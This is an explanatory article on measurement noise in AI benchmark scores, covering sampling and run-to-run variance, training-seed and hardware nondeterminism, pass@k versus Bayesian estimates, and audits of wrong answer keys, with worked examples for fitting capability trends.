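# Noise in AI Benchmark Scores and How to Model It When Fitting Capability Trends

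## What a benchmark score measures and how it can vary

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for deciding which answers count as correct. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between models, and forecasters plot them against time to judge how fast AI is improving. Benchmarks have also influenced AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts that poor results on a US military speech benchmark in 1987 helped bring on a long slump in AI research, and that a neural network's success on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the deep-learning boom.

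A published score is an estimate, because the same model would score somewhat differently on other questions, on a second attempt, or with differently worded instructions. These differences carry over into any trend fitted to the scores of many models.

### Items, runs and settings

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. Some items are multiple-choice questions with four options, while others require the model to write a computer program, which the evaluator's software tests. A run is one pass of a model through all the items, and the score is the share of items the model gets right, in one run or averaged over several. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used science benchmark, has 198 multiple-choice items in biology, physics and chemistry, so one more correct answer in a run raises that run's score by about half a percentage point.

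The evaluator has to choose several settings before a run. The prompt is the text the model receives, which consists of the item and instructions on how to answer. Temperature controls how random the model's output is. A language model produces text piece by piece, giving each possible next piece a probability. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable piece, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. Tasks with many steps also need a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it act repeatedly, for example by opening a file, changing it, running the tests and trying again.

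There is no agreed standard for these settings. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares four common programs for running GPQA-Diamond, which all use different instructions and have default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When the group varied prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant with only 198 items. Scores varied about as much when the implementation stayed the same. The scaffold mattered more. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair faults in real software projects, changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, both models from 2025.

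People who read a benchmark score rarely care about the particular items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, which readers take as evidence of strong reasoning. That interpretation involves two inferences. The first is from these items to other items of the same kind, and statistics can be used to estimate how risky it is. The second is from items of this kind to a latent capability, an ability that nobody observes directly. In a hypothetical example from the chapter, a coding benchmark's items were copied from a popular tutorial site. Scores are stable from run to run, but the best models are those that saw the site in training, so the benchmark measures memory, and a more precise score would not fix that.

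### True score and error

Educational testing has dealt with the first step for more than a century. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, trace the standard approach, classical test theory, to Charles Spearman's work in 1904 on correcting correlations for attenuation, the shrinkage that measurement error causes. The theory rests on one equation:

observed score = true score + error

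In this theory, a test-taker's true score is the average of the scores they would get over endless repetitions with equivalent tests, so their errors average zero by definition. The theory also assumes that errors are uncorrelated with true scores, so a strong test-taker is no more likely than a weak one to get a lucky score, and that errors on two equivalent tests are uncorrelated with each other. Under these assumptions, the variance of observed scores across test-takers (the average squared distance from their mean) is the variance of true scores plus the variance of errors.

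Lee and Harris stress that no definition of a repetition is right for every purpose, and that the investigator must choose one to suit the use of the scores. For AI benchmarks there are two obvious candidates. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, uses the term benchmark accuracy for performance on the fixed set of items, and generalized accuracy for performance on the wider universe of similar items. A repetition is another run on the same items when measuring benchmark accuracy, and a run on fresh items when measuring generalized accuracy. Using fresh items adds sampling error, which is the variation that arises because a benchmark holds only some of the items it could have included.

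Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that nearly all AI evaluations implicitly rely on classical test theory because they average correct answers. They think the theory's assumptions fit AI less well than they fit people. Wording, temperature and surrounding context can push a model's answers in a consistent direction, so Jo and Wilson add a separate term for each to the theory's equation. An item could have many natural phrasings, but a benchmark usually includes only one, and the same few people tend to write all the items. Any effect their style has on a model's score therefore recurs on every run.

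Noise is random error, which JCGM's international vocabulary of measurement defines as the component of measurement error that varies unpredictably over repeated measurements. Its average is generally assumed to be zero. The remaining error is systematic. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Averaging a hundred readings still gives an answer two degrees too high.

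Some systematic errors affect all models. If 4 of 200 answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%. Errors like this make the scores themselves inaccurate, but comparisons between models may still be fairly accurate. Other systematic errors affect only one model, such as when the prompt asks for an answer format that the model tends to get wrong. These errors also distort comparisons, and repeating the benchmark doesn't reveal them.

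### A benchmark of 200 items

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items drawn from a large pool, and a model succeeds with probability 0.9 on half of the items and 0.3 on the other half. The model's expected score is then 60%.

Two kinds of variation affect the score. First, items differ in difficulty. The model's success probability is 0.9 on easy items and 0.3 on hard ones, each 0.3 away from the average of 0.6, so the variance between items is 0.3² = 0.09. Second, the model's answers to the same item vary. An answer that is right with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for easy items and 0.21 for hard ones, so the variance within items is 0.15 on average. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these data variance and prediction variance, respectively.

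More items reduce both parts, while more runs reduce only the second. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the formula for a score averaged over R runs on N items:

variance of the score = (between-item variance + within-item variance / R) / N

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the standard deviation the score would have if someone repeated the whole measurement many times. For one run, it is √(0.24 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. If the evaluator only wants to know about these 200 items, the between-item part drops out because the items no longer change, leaving only run-to-run variance.

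| Runs averaged | Standard error, fresh items each time | Standard error, same 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Unlimited | 2.1 points | 0 |

The 2.1 points in the last row come from the random choice of items. Another draw of 200 items from the same pool could include 107 easy ones instead of 100, which is an ordinary difference, and the model's expected score would then be 62.1%. Repeated runs on the original items cannot reveal this variation, however many there are.

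Treating ten runs of 200 items as 2,000 separate answers gives a standard error of 1.1 points, which is about half the correct figure for new items and somewhat more than the correct figure for the same items. Zhou and colleagues measured this mistake by running 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. For the typical model, the interval from pooling all the answers was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set.

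The invented model is less consistent than the models in that experiment. On average, the real models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems, while the invented model would do so on 38% of its items. Repeated runs therefore help less on the real test, where even an unlimited number would narrow the typical model's interval by at most 14%, compared with 39% in the example. However, Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and they warn that the within-item share depends directly on that setting.

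For items marked right or wrong, the within-item and between-item variances always add up to the average success rate times one minus that rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that always solves 120 of the items and never solves the other 80 has no within-item variance, but its single-run standard error as an estimate of performance on new items is still 3.5 points. Identical scores on every run therefore don't prove that a benchmark is precise. Wang found a similar trade-off when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Between-item variation accounted for most of the total at temperature 0.2 and within-item variation for most of it at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

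The same product makes the size of the error depend on the score. For one run of 200 items, the standard error is 3.5 points at a score of 60% and 1.5 points at 95%, so errors can differ in size even when they are uncorrelated. Lee and Harris point out more generally that a single error figure for all test-takers can mislead.

### Intervals, priors and posteriors

Evaluators usually turn a standard error into a confidence interval. A 95% interval is usually the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so a run that scores 60% on 200 items has an interval from about 53% to 67%. The 95% means that if many evaluators each drew their own 200 items and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score.

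Bayesian statistics instead assigns probabilities to the true score itself. The prior is the distribution that describes what the analyst believed before seeing the data, and the posterior is that distribution updated with the data. Suppose that comparable models have true scores centred on 55%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that a new model scores 60% in one run. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives a posterior centred on 58.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The 95% credible interval is then 53% to 64%, which means that the true score has a 95% probability of lying in that range, given the statistical model, the prior and the data. The prior lowered the estimate by 1.6 points, and it would have lowered it less if the benchmark had more items. An analyst can also estimate the prior from the other models' scores, which leads to partial pooling,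 where uncertain estimates are pulled toward a group average.

Both kinds of interval cover only the sources of error that the analyst included. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows in simulations that this problem gets worse as benchmarks grow. In the running example, if the choice of prompt shifts the score with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the evaluator uses one prompt and ignores the shift, the supposed 95% interval with 200 items contains the true score, averaged over prompts, about 91% of the time. With 2,000 items, coverage falls to about 65%, because the interval is much narrower but the prompt shift is as large as before. The 2 points are an assumption, and real prompt effects vary a great deal. In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, where language models did the rating,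 conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

### From scores to trends

Messing lists forecasting among the uses of AI evaluations. Forecasts are especially vulnerable to noise because forecasters care about how much scores change and whether that change is speeding up or slowing down.

Suppose three models come out a year apart with true scores of 55%, 60% and 65% on the same 200 items, so progress is steady at 5 points a year. Each model gets one run, and each score has the run-to-run standard deviation of 2.7 points from the example. The difference between the two measured yearly gains then has a standard deviation of 6.7 points, which is larger than either true gain. The measured gains differ by 5 points or more about 46% of the time. A chart might show a rise of 2 points followed by one of 8, and a reader who took the scores as exact would see acceleration.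 The reverse order is just as likely and would look like a slowdown. With ten runs per model, differences of 5 points or more would occur only about 2% of the time.

Averaging repeated runs does not remove the systematic errors. With four wrong answer keys, scores level off near 98% however capable the models become, and this looks like a slowdown in progress. If the evaluator switches to a better scaffold halfway through the series, the later scores jump and stay high on every further run.

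## Why the same test gives different scores when repeated (from 2018)

AI researchers studied this kind of noise in training before they studied it in testing. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order of the training examples. A random number generator makes these choices, starting from a number called the seed. Changing only the seed produces a different model.

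### One training recipe, many models

The problem became prominent in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding actions that turn out well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017, presented at a 2018 conference), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different methods. The paper shows only one of the 126 ways to split the runs, so the result shows that such a difference can occur with five seeds, but not how often. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper in Henderson and colleagues' review used five seeds or fewer.

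Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games, then drew small random subsets of the runs to imitate published studies. Researchers usually reported the median score across games. Estimating it reliably took about 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 they had thought were enough. Medians from a few runs were also biased. For one algorithm, SPR, going from 5 runs to 100 changed the expected median by more than a third of SPR's lead over a rival. The paper recommended the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores, because it varies less.

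Language models showed the same effect. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) further trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on four tasks, 2,100 times in all. They varied only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which holds 0.0006% of the model's parameters. Both affected scores about equally. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, scores had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, partly because some runs failed to learn the task. The best run scored 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. A team that trains many times and publishes its best run can therefore seem to have found a better method.

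Retraining a language model is expensive, so few people have done it repeatedly. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, identical except for their starting weights. The standard deviation of the score across the ten models was 0.2 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 items, and 2.2 points on COPA, which has 100. Madaan and colleagues note that such figures are generally well below the 95% confidence interval for a single model, but that interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. The standard deviation across models was about half of one standard error on COPA but 1.6 times one standard error on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of about 6,500 reasoning items. Differences between training runs are more noticeable on large benchmarks because these have little sampling error.

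Scores also fluctuate within one training run. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters. They also trained 20 such models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between late checkpoints also varied more across starting weights (R² = 0.82) and data orders (R² = 0.86). A developer can therefore use the checkpoints from one training run to estimate how much scores would vary if the model were retrained.

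Averaging over the last few checkpoints improved predictions from small models about which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. On an average of 30 benchmarks, it raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%.

Variation between training runs is a different thing from variation between tests of one model. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) separates them with a standard identity, in which θ stands for the trained weights:

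variance of the score = average over θ of (variance of the score given θ) + variance over θ of (expected score given θ)

The first term is evaluation noise, and the second is variation across training runs. Both are noise for someone comparing two training methods, but only the first is noise for someone tracking released models, because the company released one particular set of weights. Another seed would have produced a slightly better or worse model, but that doesn't change how good the released model is. In a trend, the second term is therefore process scatter, a real difference between models, and testing a model again does not reduce it.

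### Sampling an answer

The rest of the variation arises with the weights held fixed. The pieces in which a language model writes, known as tokens, are words or parts of words. For every possible next token the network computes a number z, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities using the temperature T:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Many evaluators also set a limit called top-p. With top-p at 0.95, the software draws only from the most probable tokens that together account for 95% of the probability.

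Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. As the temperature approaches 0, the first token's probability approaches 100%.

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, may sample thousands of tokens per item. Two runs soon differ, and each token depends on the ones before it, so one run may reach the right answer and the other a wrong one. Evaluators cannot always prevent this. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of chip-design benchmarks, notes that reasoning models do not accept a fixed temperature.

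### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it involves no random draw. Its output can still change between runs because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. Just above 1, BF16 can only represent numbers in steps of about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and then adding 0.0027 also rounds back to 1. The 32-bit format FP32 has much finer steps and gives the same total in either order.

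In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that a model's answers vary between runs mainly because servers process users' requests together in batches of varying size. Many engineers had blamed the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the models, because a GPU's parallel calculations can finish in an unpredictable order. However, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that most of the individual operations give exactly the same result when a GPU repeats them on the same input. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the programs that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, split long sums into different blocks for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. One user's answer can therefore depend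 on how many other people are using the server. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines as finding the same problem on servers that use other kinds of chip.

These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a 49.75% probability of being the next word and "have" 43.91%. Under another hardware setup, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word, and the two answers diverged from there.

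To see how much this affects scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under twelve setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes, all with greedy decoding. On AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from a school mathematics competition, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups in BF16. If each of the 30 answers were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points. The model's standard deviation fell to 5.74 points in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, and to zero in FP32. For the two models that do not reason at length, it was below 2 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same reasoning model's standard deviation was only about 1 point, even though over 90% of its answers diverged at some stage in BF16.

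Both known remedies slow the model down or use more memory. Running everything in FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and at most 3.4% of answers still diverge.

Thinking Machines instead rewrote the kernels to be batch-invariant, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) that Thinking Machines had sent one prompt 1,000 times and received 80 different answers. With the new kernels, all the answers were identical. The article also reports that, in one test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the new kernels. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that such kernels add a fixed overhead,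 however little of the work needs identical answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the kernels also don't guarantee the same answer on a different type of GPU.

### Small mathematics tests

In early 2025, many research groups announced new training methods for mathematical reasoning and supported them with scores on very small tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) checked how reliable those scores were by running nine models with 20 sampling seeds each on AIME'24, AMC'23 (40 problems) and MATH500. Scores moved by 5 to 15 points between seeds, mostly on the two small tests, where one more correct answer adds about 3 points.

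Hardware seemed to matter too. The same model's score on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, even after averaging over ten seeds on each. Some of this was probably chance, since five such averages would typically span about 4 points on this test even on identical hardware.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested the new models under one standard procedure, with ten seeds for each small test. The table shows some of the average scores, including those on AIME'25, the following year's competition.

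| Model | Further training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | None (starting model) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | None (starting model) | 12.3% | 7.3% |
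| OpenThinker | Worked solutions | 30.5% | 26.0% |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but these disappeared. Of the reinforcement learning methods applied to R1-Distill 1.5B, only DeepScaleR produced gains that Hochlehnert and colleagues considered robust. Gains from training on larger models' worked solutions were much more robust, as OpenThinker's scores show.

Some of the negative verdicts depend on which measure of noise is used. Hochlehnert and colleagues stress that the gains over R1-Distill lie within the range of that model's single runs, which had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME'24. That comparison is right for a claim based on one run, but an average over ten runs is about three times as precise. They count STILL-3 among the models without significant improvement, yet its 6-point lead on AIME'24 is 2.6 standard errors if the question is only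 whether it does better on those 30 problems. On AIME'25 the lead shrinks to 1.7 points, less than one standard error, so it is reasonable to doubt whether the method helps more generally.

### Pass@1, avg@N and pass@k

Researchers summarise repeated runs in several ways. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the items. The usual estimate of it is avg@N, the share of correct answers over N runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For an item with success probability p, it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice p is unknown, so evaluators make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k attempts would include a correct one:

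pass@k for one item = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Pass@k suits tasks where something can check the attempts and keep a correct one, such as writing a program that has to pass tests. It is less suitable for ranking models because it compresses scores near the top. The invented model from earlier succeeds with probability 0.9 on half the items and 0.3 on the rest. A second model that matches it on the easy half but succeeds with probability 0.4 on the hard half leads by 5 points on pass@1 (65% to 60%) but by only 2 points on pass@8 (99% to 97%).

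Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a Bayesian alternative, which they call Bayes@N. For each item, they start from a uniform prior, under which every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After c successes in N runs, the posterior mean for that item is (c + 1) / (N + 2), as if the model had made two more attempts and succeeded once. Averaging over M items gives the estimate and its standard deviation σ:

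estimate = (N × avg@N + 1) / (N + 2)

σ² = sum over items of q(1 − q) / (M² (N + 3)), where q is the item's posterior mean

To compare two models, Hariri and colleagues divide the difference between the models' estimates by the square root of the sum of their σ² values. A ratio of 1.645 means 95% confidence that the ranking is right. The method also handles partial credit, and it can use runs of an older version of a model as a prior. In simulations, this improved rankings when there were few new runs, but using too many old runs made the rankings worse.

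They tested 20 models with up to 80 runs each on four mathematics competitions. In a comparison of 11 of the models, Bayes@N needed an average of 27 runs to settle on the final ranking on one competition and 44 on another, while the best version of pass@k needed about 49 and 70. On AIME'25 the ranking did not reliably settle within 80 runs. The comparison favours Bayes@N, because the final ranking was the one Bayes@N gave after 80 runs, and pass@k measures something else. Simple averaging produces the same rankings as Bayes@N and settles just as fast, because the Bayes@N estimate always rises with avg@N, so the main advantage of Bayes@N over averaging is that it comes with an interval.

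The equivalence holds only when all models have the same number of runs, because the prior pulls scores toward 50% more strongly when there are fewer runs. A model that averages 60% over 10 runs gets an estimate of 58.3%, which ranks it below a model that averages 59% over 80 runs and gets 58.8%. Anyone fitting a trend to scores with different numbers of runs would have to allow for this. The interval also covers only the benchmark's own items and leaves out sampling error. Even without that error, models with close scores are hard to separate. In a simulation with 30 items and true scores of 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 runs gave the right order 84% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 200 runs.

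### Does deterministic decoding remove the noise?

With temperature 0, batch-invariant kernels and fixed hardware, a model gets the same score every time, but that score still includes one draw of the noise. Each of Yuan and colleagues' twelve setups was a reasonable way to run the test, and an evaluator who made one of them fully repeatable would not have seen that the other eleven gave different scores. The spread across setups was 9.15 points for R1-Distill 7B on AIME'24. When Hochlehnert and colleagues sampled that model's answers with ten seeds, the standard deviation was 6.3 points. A single greedy run in BF16 was therefore no more precise than a single sampled run.

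Evaluators can also average sampled runs to reduce the noise. Averaging ten would reduce the 6.3 points to 2.0, whereas repeating a deterministic run would give the same score each time.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that rounding adds further noise even when evaluators sample, so BF16 may require more runs, but their data give little support for this. With 16 sampled runs per setup, the average scores of R1-Distill 7B on AIME'24 had a standard deviation across setups of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. Sampling noise alone would give about 1.6 (6.3 divided by the square root of 16). With 64 runs, the standard deviations were 0.4 and 0.7, against an expected 0.8. When the software samples tokens at random, rounding mostly changes which answers it draws.

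Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to score higher at higher temperatures, so a score from greedy decoding (temperature 0) may understate what a model can do at its recommended settings. Greedy decoding is still useful for checking whether someone else's result reproduces exactly, or whether a software change altered any answers.

### Measurements from 2026

Recent measurements on full-size benchmarks mostly show less variation. *Jais 3* (2026), a November report on Arabic-focused models, ran each model three times on every benchmark, changing only the seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. The largest variation was on a 100-question test, where the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. Test size explains most of the difference from AIME. With scores as fractions, multiplying the squared standard deviation by the number of items gives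 a within-item variance of about 0.10 for the Arabic test and 0.07 for R1-Distill 1.5B on AIME'24, so individual answers were about equally unstable on both tests.

*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle-physics software, repeated its tests five times for ten models. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 1.3 points. In 82.5% of model-task pairs, the model passed all five times or failed all five times. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which used longer web-programming tasks, 11.5% of outcomes flipped between two runs even at temperature 0.

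Three runs are enough to improve an average but too few to measure one model's variability. *LED-BENCH* (2026), a test of reading engineering drawings, reports standard deviations from 0.31 to 3.03 points across eleven models with three runs each, a roughly tenfold difference. If all eleven models were equally variable and their scores followed a bell curve, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 28% of the time.

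Converting scores to another scale can make the noise look more dramatic. *When Elo Lies* (2026) rated models on eight programming contests using Elo, a measure of relative strength from chess. MiniMax-M2's rating fell from 1832 to 1483 over three runs on identical problems, while Kimi K2's stayed within 29 points. In chess, a player with a 349-point advantage is expected to take about 88% of the points.

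How many runs are worthwhile depends on what new items cost. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per item that gives the most precise score for a fixed budget, when the aim is to estimate performance on new items:

best number of runs = √[(within-item variance × cost of a new item) / (between-item variance × cost of one answer)]

For the invented model, with variances of 0.15 and 0.09, the best number of runs per item is about 4 if writing and checking a new item costs as much as ten answers. On Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, where answers were more consistent, it would be about 2. Five runs would make sense there only if a new problem cost as much as 88 answers. They still recommend a trial with two or three runs, because a single run cannot separate the two variances. Such a trial can be inexpensive. In *GateTruth*, rerunning three Anthropic models twice more on 60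 chip-design tasks cost $5.63.

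## Wrong answer keys and faulty tests (from 2021)

A wrong answer key is a systematic error because a model that answers correctly loses the point on every run. An automatic test of a computer program can cause the same kind of error, for instance by rejecting a program that meets the task's requirements. The term "label error" covers both cases, as well as items too ambiguous to have one right answer. Since 2021, researchers have audited many popular benchmarks and found label error rates from almost zero to more than 40%.

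### The first audits

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched for label errors in ten widely used image, text and audio test sets. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used an algorithm called confident learning to flag likely errors. A model that has not trained on an item estimates the probability of each possible label, and the algorithm flags the item if another label looks much more probable than the one given. Five paid online workers then examined each flagged item. In the two largest datasets, workers examined only a random sample of the flagged items. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

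About half of the flagged items were errors. These errors made up at least 3.3% of all items on average, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.1% for the sketches of QuickDraw. The figure for ImageNet was 5.8%, but experts also found label problems in 16% of a random sample of images that the algorithm had not flagged, which raised the estimate to about 20%. More than half of the unflagged images with label problems showed two of the dataset's categories, so their labels were incomplete rather than wrong.

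Confident learning works badly when errors are common and consistent, because the model learns them from the labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large set of scanned documents, used confident learning to estimate an error rate of 2% to 6%. Human reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of pages, but the review took seven annotators about two years.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, avoided the problem by choosing items at random. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 14 experts reviewed 100 items from each. They checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key marked that option. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU items contain errors. Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the sampled items. Many errors arose when the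 benchmark's makers copied questions from other sources. In some chemistry items, part of the question had become option A and the real option D was missing.

In 2025 Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave each item to several leading models and inspected every item that at least one model answered incorrectly according to the key. In GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, they found faults in 27 of 300 items, or 9%, although their introduction gives 5%. In one problem, a farmer had ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in another. These counts are lower bounds, because faulty items were not inspected if every model's answer matched the key.

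*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 difficult academic questions. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, used human reviewers and AI to compare the chemistry and biology answers with published literature. It found that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, later ran its own check and found about 18%.

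### Audits of harder benchmarks in 2026

*HLE-Verified* (2026) extended the checking to the whole exam. Its reviewers approved 668 items as they stood and revised 1,143. They could not determine whether the other 689 were valid. They checked each item's components separately, so a revised item did not necessarily have a wrong answer key.

Also in February, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of the benchmark of 500 software repairs. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks. The most common fault was a test that required details that were not in the task description. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.

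OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems written and vetted by mathematicians. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, this version addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, fixing 135 and removing 12.

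### How auditors choose items

An audit that examines only the items models fail will find a high error rate even in a fairly clean benchmark. Suppose 5% of items have wrong keys, and a model solves 90% of the sound items but none of those with wrong keys. Out of 1,000 items, it fails 95 sound ones and all 50 with wrong keys, so 34% of its failures are label errors. If the model improves and solves 98% of the sound items on the same benchmark, it fails only 19 of them, and label errors make up 72% of its failures.

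The table shows how much the share of faulty items among those checked can differ from the share in the whole benchmark. In a December 2026 study included in the table, Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU items, as described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

| Audit | Items checked | Faulty among those checked | Faulty in whole benchmark |
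|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 flagged by algorithm | 54% | At least 5.8%, perhaps 20% |
| MMLU, Gema and colleagues | 5,700 chosen at random within subjects | More than 9% | About 6.5% |
| MMLU, Yue and Vance | 69 disputed by models | 91% | At least 1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI | 138 that o3 often failed | 59% | At least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI | 286 flagged by filter | 70% to 87% | 27% to 34% |

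The three figures for MMLU (91%, 6.5% and 1.2%) are compatible. Yue and Vance counted wrong answer keys found using models, while Gema and colleagues also counted unclear questions. A random sample is the best guide to the effect on scores, and errors found among flagged items are useful for this only as a share of the whole benchmark.

Selection can also happen while a benchmark is being built. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam wanted questions that leading models got wrong, which favours questions with wrong keys for the reason just given. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimated that about 40% of the labels were wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models had failed to classify. Benchmarks designed to stay difficult may therefore have lower ceilings than older ones.

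### The ceiling on scores

Suppose a share e of the items have wrong keys, and a model that answers one of these items correctly loses the point. If the model never gives a wrong key's answer by accident, then:

observed score = (1 − e) × true score

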